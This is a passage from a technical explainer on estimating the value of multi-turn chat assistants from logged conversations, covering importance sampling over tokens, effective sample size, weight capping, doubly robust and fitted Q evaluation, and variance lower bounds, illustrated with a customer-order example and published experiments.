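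Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 46.5% in its own conversations. A company that had logged Sonnet's conversations and compared the two models on the last reply would have found them equally good, even though they were 13 points apart when each had its own conversations.

Khraishi and colleagues think models tend to continue a format they find in the history, which helps a weak model that follows a strong one. On CoQA, models sometimes relied on earlier answers instead of rereading the text. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for the last answer fell from 0.774 to 0.730 when the earlier answers were GPT-5-nano's, although it could still consult the text. Two numbers per model, one for how its replies affect other models and one for how it responds to other models' replies, accounted for at least 70% of the variation between pairs of models.

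Splicing would have been valid in these tests because the user turns were fixed in advance and the new model would have read its own earlier replies. Per-turn scores on logged histories would still have missed the value of a whole session. With real users who react to replies, per-turn scores can't capture that value where splicing fails, because the users' reactions change the histories as well.

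However, the score on another model's history is the right one for a company that switches models mid-conversation. Khraishi and colleagues recommend running a candidate model on old conversations before such a switch. The company needs no importance ratios for this test if it ends with the candidate's reply and that reply can be graded without the user's response.

### Training on logged histories

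Developers face the same choice in training. They can train a model to write the next reply in logged conversations, or have it hold whole conversations and learn from those. The results are only indirect evidence about estimation, because they measure how good the trained assistant is, not how accurately its value was predicted. Training on the wrong histories can still produce a good assistant if it rewards the right replies.

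Gao and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with REFUEL, the training method whose notation the opening section borrowed. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to hold conversations of up to five turns with a larger Llama model that played the user. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained model's conversations beat those of the untrained one. The table shows the average win rate over the five turns for three existing training algorithms:

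| Training data | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged histories, logged last replies | 46.4% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Logged histories, new last replies | 44.3% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| Own histories, new last replies | 48.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Logged histories, new replies from a random turn to the end | 50.2% | 52.7% | 54.2% |

The two middle rows differ only in who wrote the histories. Using the model's own histories raised the win rate by 3.7, 2.0 and 2.7 points. With 500 test conversations, any one of these gains could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all three. REFUEL combines the model's own histories with training from a random turn to the end of the conversation, and reached 56.6% after two rounds.

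REFUEL's advantage appeared late in the conversation, as the drift argument predicts. Its win rate rose from 55.2% at the first turn to 58.6% at the fifth, while REBEL with logged histories and rollouts to the end of the conversation fell from 58.3% to 54.6%. Gao and colleagues conclude that methods using the model's own histories consistently beat those using logged ones, but RLOO is an exception. It did better with logged histories and rollouts to the end (50.2%) than with its own histories and training on the last reply alone (48.0%), so looking further ahead can matter more than using the model's own histories.

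The experiments by Wang and colleagues are less clear-cut. A small Gemma model reached 85.0% accuracy in conversations about maths problems after training on fixed logs, and 89.3% after training with a simulated user. Results with the simulated user varied by 3.4 points between runs, so the 4.3-point gap is not much larger than the noise. On document editing, training on fixed logs did better, scoring 33.8 against 26.1 for overlap with the reference text. Wang and colleagues blame a simulator that was too easy to please. After they trained it to behave more like their reference user, which was itself a larger language model, maths accuracy rose to 91.5% and the document-editing score to 34.6.

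Training on logged histories can also be enough. In Chen and colleagues' COBALT experiments, a model practised writing the next version of a program after reading earlier attempts and their test results from a log. This worked as well as two methods that trained on whole sessions of the model's own attempts. Programming suits this approach because the next version can still pass every test after a bad attempt, whereas a customer who has received two useless replies may already have left.

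Developers can limit how far the histories drift by collecting new ones as the assistant changes. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) scores candidate replies on logged conversations without generating the later turns, and gathers a fresh log between rounds of deployment. The same idea works for evaluation. Suppose the shop first deploys only the new assistant's second reply, for which the old log gives a value of 0.67. In the new log, the second reply already comes from the target policy, so its ratio is always 1. Weighting by the first ratio alone gives the full 0.88, with a variance per session of 2.30 instead of 5.37.

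## The size of importance weights for whole replies

In the order example, the assistant has two possible replies at each turn, and the largest weight is 8. An assistant that writes free text has too many possible replies to list, and its weights can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Importance sampling is still unbiased, but only because very rare, enormous estimates make up for estimates near zero the rest of the time.

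### Multiplying over tokens

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. If reply y_t consists of the tokens w_1, ..., w_L, its probability is

π(y_t | h_t) = π(w_1 | h_t) · π(w_2 | h_t, w_1) · ... · π(w_L | h_t, w_1, ..., w_{L−1})

The importance ratio of the reply is therefore the product of its L token ratios, and the weight of a session is the product of the ratios for all the tokens the assistant wrote in it. The user's tokens cancel as before.

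Suppose the new assistant gives each logged token, on average, a log-probability only 0.05 lower than the old one did, which is about 5% less probability. For a reply of 200 tokens, the log of the importance ratio is then about −10. For a session with five such replies it is about −50, so a typical weight is

e^−50 ≈ 2 × 10^−22

The expected weight is still 1, so a few sessions must have huge weights. If the log weight roughly follows a normal distribution with mean −50 and standard deviation s, the average weight is e^(−50 + s²/2), which equals 1 only if s is 10. About one logged session in 3.5 million then has a weight above 1. Sessions typical of the new assistant have weights around e^50, so they are about 5 × 10^21 times rarer in the log than in the new assistant's conversations. With a million logged sessions, the plain estimate would usually be below 0.00001, even if the new assistant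 solved every user's problem.

The same product is a problem for developers who train a model on replies from an older version of it. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the product's variance grows exponentially with reply length.

### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise the spread of the weights as an effective sample size. With w_i for the cumulative weight of session i, it is

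ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The ESS is n when all n weights are equal and close to 1 when one session has nearly all the weight. In the order example, the ESS is about 15% of the log, so 1,000 sessions are equivalent to 154 equally weighted ones. For the million free-text sessions above, it would be about two.

A low ESS is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high ESS is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the formula only uses logged sessions. Suppose the shop's old assistant had opened with A only once in 10,000 sessions. A log of 1,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of containing no A. In such a log, every session would open with B, half would have the right second reply, and those 500 would all have the same weight. The ESS would be 500, more than three times the original log's. The self-normalised estimate would be about 0.60 with a margin of error of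 0.04, although the true value is 0.88.

The average weight here is 0.2 instead of 1, which shows the problem. An analyst has to check this average before self-normalising, because self-normalising sets it to 1 whatever the log contains.

The estimated variance has the same weakness as the ESS. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes samplers that produce many samples with moderate weights and a small estimated variance while the estimate itself is far too low. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves a more general result about the common practice of collecting data until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. With high probability, this happens by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on how different the two distributions are. Data collection could therefore stop after the same number of sessions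 whether the two assistants are nearly identical or completely different.

### A healthy sample size with near-random rankings

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into this problem with real language models in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and used Llama 3.3 70B as the logging policy. They tried to estimate from its replies how well four other assistants would answer the same messages, treating GPT-5's scores as the true quality. Each session had only one reply, which is the easiest case for importance sampling.

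| Assistant to be evaluated | ESS, original weights | ESS, smoothed weights | Logged replies typical of this assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and system prompt | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, new system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful assistant | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The original weights were nearly useless for the last three assistants, so Landesberg and Narayan replaced each one with a smoothed value that depends mainly on the score a cheap AI judge gave the reply. The effective sample size rose above 80%, but the estimates ranked pairs of assistants correctly only 47% of the time, and random guessing would get 50%.

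An ESS of 95.4% means that the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22. A weighted average can differ from the plain average by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the rewards, so this estimate must be within 0.22 reward standard deviations of the old assistant's score. Smoothing had made the weights so nearly equal that the estimate could barely reflect any difference between the new assistant and the old one. With the unhelpful assistant left out, the typical error was still only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the remaining assistants were about as good as the one in the log.

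Landesberg and Narayan propose a different check, shown in the last column. They measure how improbable each reply is per token under the new assistant, and find the level that 90% of the new assistant's own replies stay below. Then they calculate the share of logged replies that also stay below that level. They advise against relying on the log if the share is under 70%, and only the identical assistant met that threshold.

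They also simulated token sequences whose exact probabilities they knew. For medium and large differences between the policies, the share fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, and the typical error of importance sampling grew from about 0.02 to 0.5. The reward depended only on the first token, but the ratios for the other 399 still made the estimate much less accurate.

As an alternative, Landesberg and Narayan had each assistant write new replies. They calibrated the cheap judge on a sample of GPT-5's scores, then used it to score the replies. This method ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time, but it works only because a single reply needs no answer from the user.

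### Replies the old assistant could not have written

So far every reply has had some probability under the logging policy, however small. Common settings can make that probability exactly zero.

With greedy decoding, the old assistant always picks the most probable next token, so the log contains only one reply to any given history. The surprise measure above would not detect this, because a greedy assistant's replies can also be probable under the new assistant. If instead the old assistant sampled its replies and the new one is greedy, overlap holds, but a logged reply almost never matches the new assistant's. If the old assistant gives each token of the greedy reply probability 0.8, a sampled reply matches a 200-token greedy reply about four times in 10^20.

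Many assistants use **truncated sampling**, which discards the least probable tokens at each step and chooses among the rest. If the new assistant has a 1% chance at each step of choosing a token that the old one would have discarded, the probability that a 1,000-token session avoids all such choices is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Importance sampling can estimate rewards only for sessions that avoid them. Self-normalising hides this limitation by estimating the average reward among those sessions, which will tend to have short replies because each extra token is another chance to choose one the old assistant would have discarded.

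A new system prompt usually leaves some overlap, in theory, between the replies the old and new assistants could write. But if the prompt tells the assistant to introduce itself as Robin, the old assistant will almost never have written that sentence. The new system prompt in Landesberg and Narayan's test required no such fixed phrase, yet weighting the 4,961 replies still left the equivalent of only about 30.

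A new tool removes overlap altogether. Suppose the shop's old assistant couldn't look up orders, so its second reply was always D, escalating to a human. The new assistant looks up the order whenever it has the number, but the log has no sessions with a lookup. The weighted estimate would be 0.12, from the sessions where users complained, and the self-normalised estimate would be 0.50. The true value is still 0.88. The ESS would be 16% of the log, slightly higher than when overlap holds, but the problem would be visible in the average weight of 0.24.

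With closed models, people outside the company may be unable to calculate the ratio even if it exists. They need the probability that the new assistant would give the old assistant's reply. Landesberg and Narayan reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not provide such probabilities for their chat models. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) adds that the logging policy is often unknown as well. *OTROPE* estimated the ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish the two assistants' replies. Importance sampling with these estimates was off by an average of 26 to 41 percentage points in predicting how often a model's replies would be preferred to its rivals'.

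Even when the probabilities are available, they can be too inaccurate to use. The first assistant in Landesberg and Narayan's table was identical to the logging policy, so every weight should have been 1 and the ESS 100%. Small numerical differences in the hosting service's calculations reduced the ESS to 26.2%. If five replies in a session had independent errors of this size, the ESS for an assistant compared with itself would be about 0.262^5, or 0.1%.

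### Capping the weights

Capping large weights is a common remedy, used in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. When rewards can't be negative, capping can only bias the plain estimate downward, because it reduces some terms of the sum and raises none.

Self-normalising repairs part of this, and in the order example it is possible to say exactly which assistant the result describes:

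| Cap on the weight | Plain estimate | Variance per session, plain | Self-normalised estimate | Share of A openings it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 5.37 | 0.88 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 33% |

The self-normalised estimates are correct values for assistants that open with A less often than the new one does. Shen and colleagues give the general rule. If the analyst replaces the weight W of a session τ with some function φ(W), the estimate describes sessions with the distribution

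Q(τ) = P_{π_b}(τ) · φ(W(τ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A lower cap moves Q towards the old assistant. In longer conversations, Q may not match any assistant at all, because the cap can apply or not depending on what the user wrote.

Capping adds bias to the self-normalised estimator here and barely reduces its variance, which stays between 0.35 and 0.40 per session for every cap in the table. A cap wouldn't help in the free-text example either. In a log of a million sessions, probably none would have a weight above 50, and the plain estimate would still be close to zero.

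Training methods change the weights in further ways that would harm an evaluation. Some cap each token's ratio separately, which avoids the product but treats each token as if the earlier ones didn't matter. Others take the geometric mean of the token ratios so that long replies don't get extreme weights. In the free-text example, this would turn a typical weight of 2 × 10^−22 into 0.95. Nearly all sessions would then count almost equally, and the estimate would be close to the old assistant's value.

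Shen and colleagues use a smooth function that shrinks both very small and very large weights. A model trained this way averaged 70.0% on four maths tests, compared with 59.1% for the best existing method they tried. Such biased weights can still improve a model, but a good training result doesn't show that they would estimate the model's value correctly.

### Choosing among recorded options

The simulation in which only the first token mattered suggests a better solution, which is to leave out ratios for choices that the two assistants make in the same way. Suppose that before each reply, a program chooses an option o_t, such as asking a question, answering or using a tool. A language model then writes the reply. Let μ(o | h) be the probability of the option and G(y | h, o) the probability that the model writes y once the option is fixed. If both assistants use the same model G, the ratio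 for option and reply together is

[μ_e(o_t | h_t) · G(y_t | h_t, o_t)] / [μ_b(o_t | h_t) · G(y_t | h_t, o_t)] = μ_e(o_t | h_t) / μ_b(o_t | h_t)

G cancels for the same reason as the user response distribution T, so the calculation requires no token probabilities. The session's weight is the product of the option ratios. The rest of the importance sampling proof applies unchanged.

The gain is large. Suppose the old program chose among three options with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The squared ratio of new to old probability then averages 1.32 per reply, or 1.32^5 ≈ 4 over five replies. The effective sample size is therefore about 25% of the log, even if each reply has 200 tokens.

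*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a log in the same way. The system chooses a prompt for each user, a fixed language model turns the prompt into a sentence, and the user responds to the sentence. A company can use this method even with a closed model, because it only needs the probabilities of its own prompt choices.

The log has to contain the option the program chose. Labelling the replies afterwards, such as by whether they contain a question mark, is not enough. Two assistants may ask questions equally often but ask different ones, and then the probabilities of the text within each label don't cancel. The language model also has to receive the same instructions and use the same settings under both policies.

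If the generator changes from G_b to G_e, the full ratio gains a second factor:

[μ_e(o_t | h_t) / μ_b(o_t | h_t)] · [G_e(y_t | h_t, o_t) / G_b(y_t | h_t, o_t)]

The second factor is again a product over tokens. An analyst who leaves it out estimates the value of a hybrid that chooses options like the new model but words its replies like the old one. In the order example, suppose A and B are options and the new model buries the request for the order number in a long paragraph, so that only 60% of users answer it instead of 90%. The option ratios still give 0.88, but the true value is 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. The analyst could not detect the difference from the log, because no user in it saw the new paragraph. The method is therefore suitable for testing a new rule for when to ask or use a tool, but not a new language model.

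### Estimating probabilities that are already known

When there are only a few options, an analyst can estimate the old program's probabilities by counting how often it chose each one. Using these estimates can work better than using the true probabilities, even when the company recorded them.

Take the single-turn example, in which A has probability 0.2 and the reward is 1 if the user gives the order number. Suppose that by chance, 230 of 1,000 users received A instead of the expected 200. If the users respond at the usual rates, 207 of them give the number, as do 154 of the 770 who received B. The true probabilities give

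(207 × 0.8 / 0.2 + 154 × 0.2 / 0.8) / 1,000 ≈ 0.87

while the observed frequencies give

(207 × 0.8 / 0.23 + 154 × 0.2 / 0.77) / 1,000 = 0.76

which is the correct value. The observed frequencies correct for the surplus of A in this particular log. In large logs, they reduce the variance per session from 2.31 to 0.30.

*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) extends this to sequences of decisions. It proves that the variance in large logs falls further if the estimated probabilities depend on the history, even when the old policy ignored it. The shop's old assistant picked C or D at random, whatever the user had said. Suppose an analyst still estimates the probabilities by counting the first replies, and by counting C and D separately after each combination of first reply and user answer. The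 variance then falls from 5.37 to about 0.25.

Estimating the old policy's probabilities from the log increases bias when the log is small. A complaint after reply A occurs in only 2% of logged sessions, so a log of 50 sessions would contain about one, too few to estimate how often D followed. Most histories in real conversations are unique, so simple counting would give almost every logged option an estimated probability of 1, and the weights would hardly reflect the old policy. The analyst instead has to estimate the probabilities with a model that learns from similar histories.

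Zhou and colleagues assume that this model can represent the true policy, and that no option has a probability too close to zero. Their result doesn't cover errors like the 16-point one discussed earlier, which came from a poor model. It also doesn't hold for marginalised importance sampling, which weights each situation by how often the two policies reach it. Adding history increases that estimator's variance.

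### Counting similar replies together

If a program can choose among a thousand prompts, even the option ratios vary too much. Kiyohara and colleagues point out that different prompts often lead to similar sentences, and that users only see the sentence. They therefore compare how likely each policy is to produce something close to the logged sentence. Applied to a reply in a conversation, the ratio becomes

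π_e(φ(y_t) | h_t) / π_b(φ(y_t) | h_t)

where φ(y_t) stands for the replies similar to y_t, with closer ones counting more. The company can estimate both probabilities by having each assistant write many replies to the same history and measuring how many resemble the logged one. Overlap becomes a weaker requirement, because the old assistant only needs to have had some chance of writing a similar reply.

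How similar the replies must be is a trade-off. A wide neighbourhood brings the ratios closer to 1 and reduces the variance, but it groups replies that users may react to differently. To see what this assumes, divide the possible replies into separate groups and let g be the group of the logged reply. After weighting, a reply in g followed by user turn x has total probability

π_e(g | h_t) · Σ_{y∈g} [π_b(y | h_t) / π_b(g | h_t)] · T(x | h_t, y)

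The new assistant determines how often each group occurs, but the old one still determines which replies within the group users saw. The result is correct if users respond the same way to every reply in the group, or if both assistants write the replies within each group in the same proportions, as they do with recorded options and a shared generator. In a longer session, the replies in a group must also have the same effect on everything that follows, including the new assistant's later replies.

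If a text-similarity measure put replies A and B in one group, the first ratio in the order example would be 1 for every session. The estimate would be 0.67, the same as if the analyst had dropped that ratio. Weighting by a poor measure of similarity can cause as large an error as splicing.

Kiyohara and colleagues tested the method by using it to learn which prompt to choose, so their results don't directly measure how accurately it estimates a value. In one test, a program chose among 1,000 prompts for writing film descriptions. The test used 50,000 logged choices and replaced real users with a model trained on film ratings. Over 25 trials, their method improved the average rating about five times as much as the other methods did. In a simpler simulation, it did better with 500 logged choices than the others did with 8,000.

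*OTROPE* also uses similarity but needs no probabilities. The new assistant writes replies to a set of prompts, and a program converts these and the logged replies into points in space, with similar texts close together. *OTROPE* then uses optimal transport to choose weights for the logged replies so that they match the new ones with as little total movement as possible. With these weights alone and 1,600 human-labelled replies, the average error in a win rate was 0.26, about the same as for importance sampling with estimated ratios. The error fell to 0.07 when *OTROPE* used the weights to correct the scores of AI judges. This correction requires the judges' errors to be similar for similar replies.

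*OTROPE* leaves multi-turn conversations to future work, and extending it to them would be difficult. The new assistant can easily write the examples that the log has to match when they are single replies, but examples of whole sessions would need users who respond to the new assistant.

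## Doubly robust and fitted-value estimators

Importance sampling relies entirely on logged rewards, so a few sessions with large weights can decide the result. An analyst can reduce this dependence by training a model to predict how well a session will end, then using the weights only to correct the model's errors. If those errors are small, large weights distort the estimate less. These estimators also score new replies at logged histories, but this isn't splicing because they never place a logged user turn after a new reply.

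### The doubly robust recursion

Let Q(h_t, y_t) be the expected reward from turn t onwards if the assistant sends y_t after history h_t and the target policy writes all later replies. A value model Q̂ predicts this number. Averaging its predictions over the replies that the target policy might send gives the predicted value of the history:

V̂(h_t) = Σ_y π_e(y | h_t) · Q̂(h_t, y)

Jiang and Li combine the model with the log by working backwards through each session. They set V_DR(K+1) = 0 after the last reply and then calculate, for each turn from K down to 1,

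V_DR(t) = V̂(h_t) + ρ_t · [r_t + V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(h_t, y_t)]

The average of V_DR(1) over all sessions is the doubly robust estimate. Each term uses the user's messages in a legitimate way:

| Term | Reply it concerns | User turns it uses |
|---|---|---|
| V̂(h_t) | New replies from the target policy | Logged turns up to x_t, and none after the new reply |
| ρ_t | The logged reply | Logged turns up to x_t |
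| r_t + V_DR(t+1) | The logged reply | The logged answer x_{t+1} and everything after it |
| Q̂(h_t, y_t) | The logged reply | Logged turns up to x_t |

New text appears only in V̂(h_t). When an assistant writes free text, the analyst can't list every possible reply, but can sample several from the target policy, score each one without continuing the conversation, and average the scores.

The estimate is unbiased because the two predictions cancel on average:

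Σ_y π_b(y | h_t) · ρ_t · Q̂(h_t, y) = Σ_y π_e(y | h_t) · Q̂(h_t, y) = V̂(h_t)

This leaves ρ_t · [r_t + V_DR(t+1)], which is per-decision importance sampling written as a recursion. The cancellation holds for any Q̂, so a bad model affects the estimator's variance but not its average.

In the order example, the exact values are 0.95 for opening with A and 0.6 for opening with B. After the user's answer, the session is worth 1 if they gave the number and 0.5 if they complained. Take a logged session in which the assistant sent A, the user gave the number, and the assistant then escalated the case, which failed. Importance sampling counts this session as 0, because the target policy never escalates after getting a number. The doubly robust estimate is

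V_DR(2) = 1 + 0 · (0 − 0) = 1

V_DR(1) = 0.88 + 4 · (1 − 0.95) = 1.08

The session still provides the information that a user gave the number after A. The table shows what happens with better and worse value models:

| Value model | Its own estimate | Average after correction | Variance per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0 everywhere | 0 | 0.88 | 5.37 |
| Predicts 0.5 everywhere | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
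| Ignores the first reply | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Exact | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.254 |

The first row is plain importance sampling. The third model predicts 0.67 after both A and B, the same error as splicing, but the correction adds the missing 0.21. With the exact model, the estimate requires about 2.4 times as many logged sessions as a live test, compared with 51 times for importance sampling.

A poor model can also increase the variance. If the analyst counts failures instead of successes, importance sampling has a variance of 0.35, and a model that predicts 0.5 everywhere raises it to 1.48.

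The analyst needs to fit the value model to different sessions from those used for the correction. Otherwise, a flexible model could memorise each session's reward, which would reduce the differences between rewards and predictions, and therefore the correction, to zero. This is a serious risk with conversations because almost every history is unique. Jiang and Li therefore split the log in two, fit a model to each half and apply it to the other, so that every session still contributes to the estimate. In their tests on a standard control problem, in which a car has to climb a hill, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than both ordinary and self-normalised importance sampling. In a sailing problem, self-normalised importance sampling did just as well in two of four comparisons.

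### A correction that uses the wrong answer

Someone could easily turn this recursion back into splicing. Suppose an analyst has the target policy write a new reply y′_t and treats the logged user turn as the answer to it:

V_bad(t) = V̂(h_t) + [r′_t + V̂(h_t, y′_t, x_{t+1}) − Q̂(h_t, y′_t)]

where r′_t is a grade for the new reply. This is tempting because y′_t comes from the target policy, so the formula seems to need no importance ratio and has no large weights.

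If a real user had answered y′_t, the bracket would average zero for an exact model, because Q is defined as the average over users' answers to that reply. But the user in the log was answering y_t. In the order example, the spliced histories are worth 0.67 on average, as before, while the exact predictions for the new replies average 0.88. The bracket therefore averages −0.21, and adding it changes a correct estimate of 0.88 to 0.67.

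A different model of the first reply would not help, because V̂(h_t) and Q̂(h_t, y′_t) cancel regardless of what they predict, leaving the spliced estimate. Its variance per session is only 0.08, less than a third of the valid estimator's variance with an exact model, so the wrong answer would also look more precise.

### Fitted Q evaluation

The value model has to come from somewhere, and the log contains no sessions written by the target policy. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced a simple method called fitted Q evaluation. The original version repeats the same update many times on a log of separate steps. For conversations of limited length, the analyst can instead work backwards:

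1. Fit a model that predicts the final reward from the history and the last reply.
2. Go back one turn. For each logged reply y_t and the answer x_{t+1} it received, have the target policy write new replies to the resulting history h_{t+1}, and score them with the model from step 1.
3. Add the average score to any reward r_t, and fit a model that predicts this sum from h_t and y_t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the first reply, then average V̂ over the opening messages.

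The user turn x_{t+1} always follows the logged reply it answered. New replies come last and receive only a score.

With enough sessions in the order example, the analyst learns in step 1 that looking up the order always works after a number and that escalating works half the time after a complaint. Averaging those scores over the logged answers gives the exact values, 0.95 for A and 0.6 for B, and a final average of 0.88. The analyst never uses the logging policy's probabilities, and in a large log the variance per session is about 0.25.

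The method works this well because the log covers all four second-turn histories in the example. When the log contains no reply similar to a new one, the new reply's score is an extrapolation. For example, the earlier assistant that couldn't look up orders always escalated, so its log contains no lookups. If the model estimates that a lookup succeeds with probability q once the user has given the number, fitted Q evaluation gives 0.12 + 0.76q, which ranges from 0.12 to 0.88. Every logged session in which the user gave the number ended in failure, so a model whose predictions depend little on the reply would estimate a q near zero.

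*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* proves a two-part error bound for fitted Q evaluation. The first part shrinks as the log grows, while the second depends on how well the chosen type of model can represent the values at each step and doesn't shrink with more data. Both are multiplied by the square root of a coefficient that measures how much more often a situation could occur under other policies than it does in the log. When a situation is a whole conversation history, that coefficient involves the same products of ratios as the cumulative weight. Fitted Q evaluation therefore avoids large weights in the calculation, but its guarantee still weakens as policies diverge and conversations get longer. In practice a good model may generalise better than this worst case, though the log can't be used to confirm this for replies that the old assistant never gave.

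A simpler method is to predict the rewards that followed in logged sessions. *Iterative Policy Optimization* trains its scoring model this way. Because the old assistant wrote the rest of each logged session, the model predicts the rewards expected when the old assistant continues the session, not the new one. In the order example, such a model would lead to an estimate of 0.44, the same as weighting by the first ratio alone.

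That can be enough to improve an assistant. *Iterative Policy Optimization* relies on a classical theorem that if a new policy's replies score at least as well on average as the old policy's at every history, the new policy is at least as good over whole conversations. The theorem doesn't show how much better it is. The scores are reliable only for the kinds of replies that the old assistant gave, so the paper suggests making the deployed assistant vary its tone, length and use of emoji at random. The log would then cover more replies, but it would come from a different policy, and the scores would need an off-policy correction.

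### What "doubly robust" promises

As Thomas and Brunskill explain, doubly robust estimation gives good estimates if either the model is accurate or the logging policy's probabilities are known. The estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, provided the probabilities are correct and there is overlap. If the model is exact, the bracketed term in the recursion averages zero for every logged reply, so multiplying it by a wrong ratio adds no bias.

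Earlier, an analyst who believed that the old assistant sent A with probability 0.36 instead of 0.2 got an importance sampling estimate of 0.57. Suppose the same analyst now uses the doubly robust estimator, with either the exact model or the one that ignores the first reply:

| | Exact model | Model that ignores the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A at 0.36 instead of 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

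If both are wrong, an error remains, however large the log. For a mistake about the first reply, with everything later correct, the error is

Σ_y π_e(y | h_1) · [π_b(y | h_1) / π̂_b(y | h_1) − 1] · [Q(h_1, y) − Q̂(h_1, y)]

where π̂_b is the probability the analyst used. Each term multiplies an error in the probabilities by an error in the model. Two small errors therefore nearly disappear, while two large ones can do real damage. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* had to estimate its logging probabilities, so its doubly robust satisfaction scores depend heavily on how well its model predicted the star ratings.

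Both safeguards can also fail at once when the probabilities are exactly right. The analyst may know for certain that the old assistant never looked up an order. After a user gives the number, the logged reply is always to escalate, which the target policy would never do, so ρ_2 = 0 and

V_DR(2) = V̂(h_2) + 0 · [R − Q̂(h_2, y_2)] = V̂(h_2)

The estimate is 0.12 + 0.76q again, the same as for fitted Q evaluation. Knowing the probabilities only helps if there is overlap.

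### When the correction disappears

When the ratio is zero at any turn t, V_DR(t) equals the model's prediction V̂(h_t), regardless of what the user wrote after that reply or how the session ended. If the new assistant always gives the same reply to the same history, and its first reply differs from the logged one, the session contributes only a prediction based on its opening message.

For free text, exact zeros are less common than tiny ratios, but the result is similar. In the earlier example of five replies of 200 tokens each, the average weight in a log of a million sessions was usually below 0.00001. The final rewards are the log's only direct evidence of how the sessions ended, but with an average weight that small, they change the doubly robust estimate by less than 0.00001 if rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1.

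*OTROPE* proves this for single replies. If the ratios in a log average at most a, the correction is at most a times the model's largest error. So when a is small, the correction can't fix a model that is far off. The correction is right on average only because a few enormous weights make it huge in rare logs, which also makes the variance large.

The experiments in *OTROPE* used AI judges as the value model. In one test, the judges alone misjudged a win rate by an average of 25.6 percentage points, and the doubly robust estimate was off by 12.9. Adding the judges' average error on the old model's replies, without any ratios, left an error of 10.5 points. The doubly robust estimate was more accurate than this unweighted correction in only three of eight comparisons. The unweighted correction assumes that the judges are equally wrong about the old and new models' replies. It can do well when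 that is roughly true, but a company can't tell whether it is from the old replies alone.

### The best possible unbiased estimate

Even with an exact value model, the variance in the order example was 0.254. Jiang and Li prove that no one can do better without further assumptions. Their proof covers processes, such as conversations, in which the state is the whole history, so the possible sessions form a tree and two different histories never lead to the same state.

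For such processes, with a finite set of possible messages and a reward at the end, the variance per session of any unbiased estimator is at least

Σ_{t=1}^{K+1} E_b[ρ_{1:t−1}² · Var(V(h_t) | h_{t−1}, y_{t−1})]

Here V(h_t) is the true value of the history under the target policy, ρ_{1:0} is 1, and the last term stands for the final reward. The formula adds up how unpredictable users are at each point, multiplied by the squared weight of the conversation so far. In the order example:

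- The opening message is always the same, so it adds 0.
- The user's answer to the first reply adds 0.074.
- The outcome of escalating after a complaint adds 0.18.

The total is 0.254, which the doubly robust estimator reaches with an exact model. An exact model removes the variance from the old assistant's choice of replies but not the variance from users, because the analyst has to learn from the log how users respond to each reply.

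In the example with five free-text replies of 200 tokens, the squared weight in this formula averages e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. If the final outcome is at all unpredictable across those sessions, the lower bound is also enormous, and no unbiased estimator can get below it using the same log and assumptions.

Given this bound, an analyst who wants less variance must either accept some bias or assume more about users, such as that similar histories lead to similar responses. Jiang and Li are wary of extra assumptions in evaluation because each one makes the estimate less credible. They show that the bound is lower if different histories can count as the same state, which the next section covers.

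### Adding a model of the user's response

Another possible assumption is that the analyst can predict what users will say. Jiang and Li describe a variant that replaces the prediction Q̂(h_t, y_t) with

R̂(h_t, y_t) + V̂(h_{t+1}) · T̂(x_{t+1} | h_t, y_t) / T(x_{t+1} | h_t, y_t)

where R̂ predicts the immediate reward and T̂ is a model of the user's response. The estimate remains unbiased because averaging the second part over real users gives Σ_x T̂(x | h_t, y_t) · V̂(h_t, y_t, x), the value the model expected. The added term cancels much of the variation caused by the user's answer.

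Nobody knows T, so this formula is impractical as it stands. If the analyst trusts the user model, they can treat the two probabilities as equal and subtract R̂(h_t, y_t) + V̂(h_{t+1}). In the order example with exact models, this lowers the variance from 0.254 to 0.18.

The variant does not correct errors in the user model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 34% of users give the number after either reply, which makes its own estimate 0.67. In the ordinary doubly robust estimator, logged answers to A would show the error and raise the estimate to 0.88. In the variant, V̂(h_2) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The logged answers therefore have no effect, and the estimate stays at 0.67.

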